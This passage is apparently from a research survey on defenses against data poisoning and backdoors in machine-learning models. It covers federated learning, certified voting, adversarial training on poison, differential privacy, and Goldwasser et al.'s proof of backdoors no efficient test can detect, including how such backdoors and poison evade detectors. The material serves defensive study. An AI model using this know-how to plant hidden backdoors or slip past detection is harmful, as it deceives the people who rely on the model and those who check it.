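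Lukas and Kerschbaum then attacked their own defenses. In one attack, the attacker controls only the data. They create eight small triggers, put one in each poisoned image, and use several together at test time. The repair weakens the model's response to each trigger but doesn't eliminate it, so the combined triggers still succeeded at least 35% of the time, even when the defender had 5% of the data as trusted images. The detector usually caught this attack. In the other attack, the attacker controls training and plants the backdoor in a random subset of the weights. This attack succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's AUROC was at most 0.66.

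They found no attack using data alone that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. This only weakly supports the sturdiness explanation. They describe just one data-only attack designed for their defenses, with one amount of poison per data set. On CIFAR-10, detection also hardly improved with more poison once the backdoor worked nearly every time, so an attacker could add poison to make the backdoor more durable with little extra risk of detection. The defender also needs images she is certain are clean, which many poisoning defenses don't require.

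### Federated learning outside the laboratory

An attack can also fail because the attacker controls too little. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues found that poisoning does much less harm to federated learning under realistic conditions than earlier papers had claimed. They studied only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors.

Earlier papers assumed that attackers could control up to 25% of the participating devices. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for an attacker who can only change the data on a device, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and can send any update.

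The server also picks only a small share of devices each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all devices are compromised, at least one compromised device takes part in about one round in 200. With 5,000 devices per round, which Shejwalkar and colleagues give as the upper end for real systems, at least one would take part in about 39% of rounds.

Even when the server simply averaged the updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under direct manipulation of the updates. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, direct manipulation reduced accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. On a third data set, of handwritten characters, the paper gives the drop in accuracy from direct manipulation as 10 points in one place and about 2 in another.

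A simple defense removed most of the remaining damage. If an update u is longer than a fixed limit τ, the server shrinks it to

u · τ / ‖u‖

before averaging. With this rule, attacks cost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy on all three data sets, even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices compromised, the loss stayed below 5 points.

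These tests were demanding in that Shejwalkar and colleagues built stronger attacks than those already published. But the limits on the attacker explain much of the result. When the attacker controlled 10% of devices, the attacks became effective, and two defenses failed to provide the protection that theory guaranteed for up to 25%. Two of the team's four members worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they knew what conditions were realistic but perhaps also had a reason to find the systems safe.

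Later attack papers reach more pessimistic conclusions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports breaking eight defenses by keeping the malicious updates consistent from round to round, so that their effects don't cancel out. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports getting past eight defenses with compromised devices that never communicate with one another. These results contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues only if the attacks also work from a tiny share of devices. *BadSampler* (2024) describes an attack designed for the production conditions they considered.

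### A guarantee by majority vote

Certified defenses are the clearest examples of sturdy defenses, because a correct proof rules out every attack within the budget it assumes. The proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes only a few lines.

It is a voting defense, in which the defender trains k models on separate parts of the data. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. If the assignment depended on an example's position in a list, an attacker could insert one image at the top and shift all the others into different parts. Training must also be deterministic, so the defender sorts the examples and fixes the random seeds.

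Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, and the attacker makes ρ changes. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then keeps at least n₁ − ρ votes, and the runner-up has at most n₂ + ρ, so the winner's lead is at least

(n₁ − ρ) − (n₂ + ρ) = n₁ − n₂ − 2ρ

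The result can't change as long as this is positive. If it is zero, the two classes tie, and a fixed rule picks the one listed first. Ties aside, the prediction is therefore safe whenever

ρ ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

For example, suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 130 voting "stop," 60 voting "speed limit," and the rest divided among other signs. The lead is 70 votes, so 35 insertions or deletions could at most tie the vote at 95 each. The guarantee therefore covers 35 changes if the tie-breaking rule favors "stop," and 34 if it favors "speed limit."

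If the training set has 50,000 images, 35 is 0.07% of it. Gradient matching usually poisons 1%, or 500 images. It also alters existing images instead of adding new ones, and each altered image counts as one deletion and one insertion, possibly in different parts, so 35 changes cover only 17 altered images. To certify a prediction against 500 altered images, the defender would need a lead of 2,000 votes, and therefore at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images.

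Models trained on so little data are inaccurate, which severely limits the method. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
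| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

On CIFAR-10, using more models reduces both accuracy and the typical guarantee, because the models disagree too much to produce large leads. With 250 models, each was right only 35% of the time on average.

Levine and Feizi get much better results against an attacker who can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn general features from all of them and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.02% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels.

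*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends voting to obtain stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. There may be little room for further improvement, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defense can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn as much as possible from little data.

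### What a certificate settles

The guarantee compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without the poison, and doesn't ensure that either is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't also fool a cleanly trained model. If a sticker makes even a cleanly trained model misread a stop sign, that is an evasion attack, which the voting proof doesn't rule out.

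Within these limits, an outsider can refute the claim only by finding an error in the proof or the code. An attack with 500 poisoned images might well change a prediction certified against 35, but it wouldn't count as a break. Certified defenses can therefore remain unbroken without protecting anyone against a realistic amount of poison. They may also do better than guaranteed, since the proof assumes that every poisoned example switches one model's vote to the runner-up, and most poison is probably less effective.

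A defense without a proof usually comes with a much larger claim, for instance that it stops attacks that poison 1% or even 10% of the data. The evidence is a list of attacks that failed, so a better attack can refute the claim.

Certificates against adversarial examples involve a similar compromise. They guarantee that a prediction won't change if the attacker moves the image by less than a certain distance, which is often small too. Levine and Feizi developed their voting method from their earlier defense, which hides most of an image's pixels from the classifier. The voting method does much the same with training examples instead of pixels. On ImageNet, the earlier defense certified the median image against changes to 16 of its about 50,000 pixels at the usual resolution.

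However, an evasion attacker who exceeds the usual per-pixel limit risks making the change visible, while a poisoner who can upload 35 photographs can often upload 500 without attracting more attention. The car maker therefore needs some other reason to think the attacker will stay within the poisoning budget.

### Training on simulated poison

The most robust test-time defenses without proofs use adversarial training, and Geiping and colleagues adapted the idea to poisoning in 2021. Their method changes each step of training as follows:

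1. The defender takes a small batch of training images and randomly divides it into "poisons" and "targets," with 75% poisons in the strongest version.
2. She picks the most common label among the poisons as the false label for the targets.
3. She runs five steps of gradient matching, altering the poisons so that training on them would make the model give the targets the false label.
4. She trains the model on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their correct labels.

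The model learns in this way to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. The defender has an advantage over a real attacker in step 3 because she can compute the poison on the exact model she is training instead of on a surrogate.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim. When the victim only fine-tuned an existing model, the attacker had an exact copy of that model. Geiping and colleagues tested the defense both with the attacker's own method in step 3 and with gradient matching. Bullseye Polytope, one of the attacks, is an improved form of feature collision.

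| Attack | What the victim trains | Success without the defense | Defense trained on the same attack | Defense trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole model, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
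| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The defense still reduced the success of gradient matching when 10% of the training set, every image in one class, was poisoned. In a test on the last layer only, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and made training take about five times as long. It was also sensitive to its main setting, the percentage of poisons in each batch. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 70% of the time when this was 50% instead of 75%, and 90% of the time when it was 25%. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures stopped the same attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, although Geiping and colleagues had set those filters to look for the exact number of poisoned images.

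Results against visible backdoor triggers were weaker. A small browser-logo trigger worked on an undefended model 79.7% of the time. Training against patches optimized to be as harmful as possible didn't help (79.9%), whereas pasting in random patches from other photographs reduced the rate to 25.6%.

The tests have other limitations too. Each success rate for gradient matching comes from 20 trials, so an attack that failed in all 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defense while computing the poison, but this made the poison harder to optimize and weakened the attack. They call this gradient masking. In the evasion literature, gradient masking was often a sign that a defense needed to be tested with a better attack.

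The defense doesn't appear in the narrow or the broad count. That isn't enough to call it unbroken, because the counts don't cover every attack paper, and all the results above come from its developers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to keep a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set. To do this, the training procedure has to limit the influence of each example, which should limit the influence of a poisoned example too. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

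P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

If m examples differ, applying the inequality m times replaces e^ε with e^(mε). Let S be the set of models that misread the stop sign at the end of the attacker's street, and suppose clean training produces such a model 0.1% of the time. With ε = 1, five poisoned examples can raise this to at most 14.8%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. The version used for deep networks also adds a small constant to the right-hand side, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

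To make training private, the defender caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise. According to Geiping and colleagues, earlier work found that the noise provides most of the protection against poisoning. The noise also makes the model less accurate. In their test of the Bullseye Polytope attack, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% at the two lower noise levels. The highest level reduced it only to 85%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. Against the browser-logo trigger, private training lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and the backdoor worked 94.4% of the time, compared with 79.7% without private training.

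A defender could add enough noise to stop these attacks, but the model would probably be useless. Attackers can also adapt by shortening the gradients they use to make the poison and adding noise to them, as the defender does in training. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against a few poisoned examples, but at the noise levels in these tests it was a poor defense against larger numbers of them.

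### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is a theoretical limit to how sturdy some backdoor defenses can be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

Suppose the car maker pays another company to train its classifier. In the first construction, the company adds a component that checks whether part of the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the output if it does. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The car maker could test the classifier on as many photographs as it liked and would never find one that triggered the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. But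 an engineer who looked inside the model might notice the signature checker.

The second construction withstands inspection of all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose output for an image x is the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The trainer normally draws the vectors gᵢ at random, never changes them, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any image then shifts the quantity inside each cosine by about half a cycle. Since

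cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa)

every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. Without s, the altered vectors look random. Telling them apart from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network of a more common type, based on a different assumption.

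Retraining the model a little might not help either. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add one layer to any network so that its outputs stay the same but further gradient descent doesn't change it at all. This works with the signature backdoor, but the paper leaves open whether the second kind of backdoor can be made equally persistent. Averaging the model's output over noisy copies of each input can neutralize small triggers without detecting them, but an attacker who expects this can use a larger trigger.

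The result rules out a detector that works on every model from an untrusted trainer, which matters because most backdoor defenses act on a trained model. Detectors may still work on the backdoors people plant today, and the second construction doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

It also has little bearing on an attacker who can only poison data. The malicious trainer in the second construction can follow the training procedure exactly and use clean data, as long as he controls the random numbers. A data poisoner controls neither the random numbers nor the structure of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, citing Spectral Signatures. Qi and colleagues defeated Spectral Signatures in the same year by poisoning only data, which weakens that evidence, but they did not prove that other tests would miss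 their attack.

### Who has tried to break them

Adversarial training against evasion has a good reputation because outsiders attacked it and mostly failed. Few poisoning defenses have a comparable record. Limiting the length of updates in federated learning comes closest. Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked it with new methods and it withstood them, but only when the attacker controlled few devices.

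Other evidence of sturdiness comes from proofs or from the developers' own tests. Voting has a proof, but it often covers only tiny poisoning budgets. The decoy-branch defense and adversarial training on poisons did well against adaptive attacks, but their developers chose those attacks. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method failed against their own data-only attack, and the case for their approach depends on the detector catching what the repair misses.

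None of the ten defenses in the narrow count belongs to the robust training family, which includes voting, private training and adversarial training on poisons. Robust training may be sturdier than filtering, or outsiders may have attacked it less because filters are easier to attack. An attacker can look up the score a filter uses and design poison that scores as normal. Mujkanovic and colleagues broke graph defenses that change how the network trains as well as ones that filter, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

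An outside team could test adversarial training on poisons by computing the poison on many defended surrogates at once, each with different starting weights, as Huang and colleagues did with undefended ones. The defended surrogates, and the victim models needed to check whether the attack worked, would each take about five times as long to train as undefended models.
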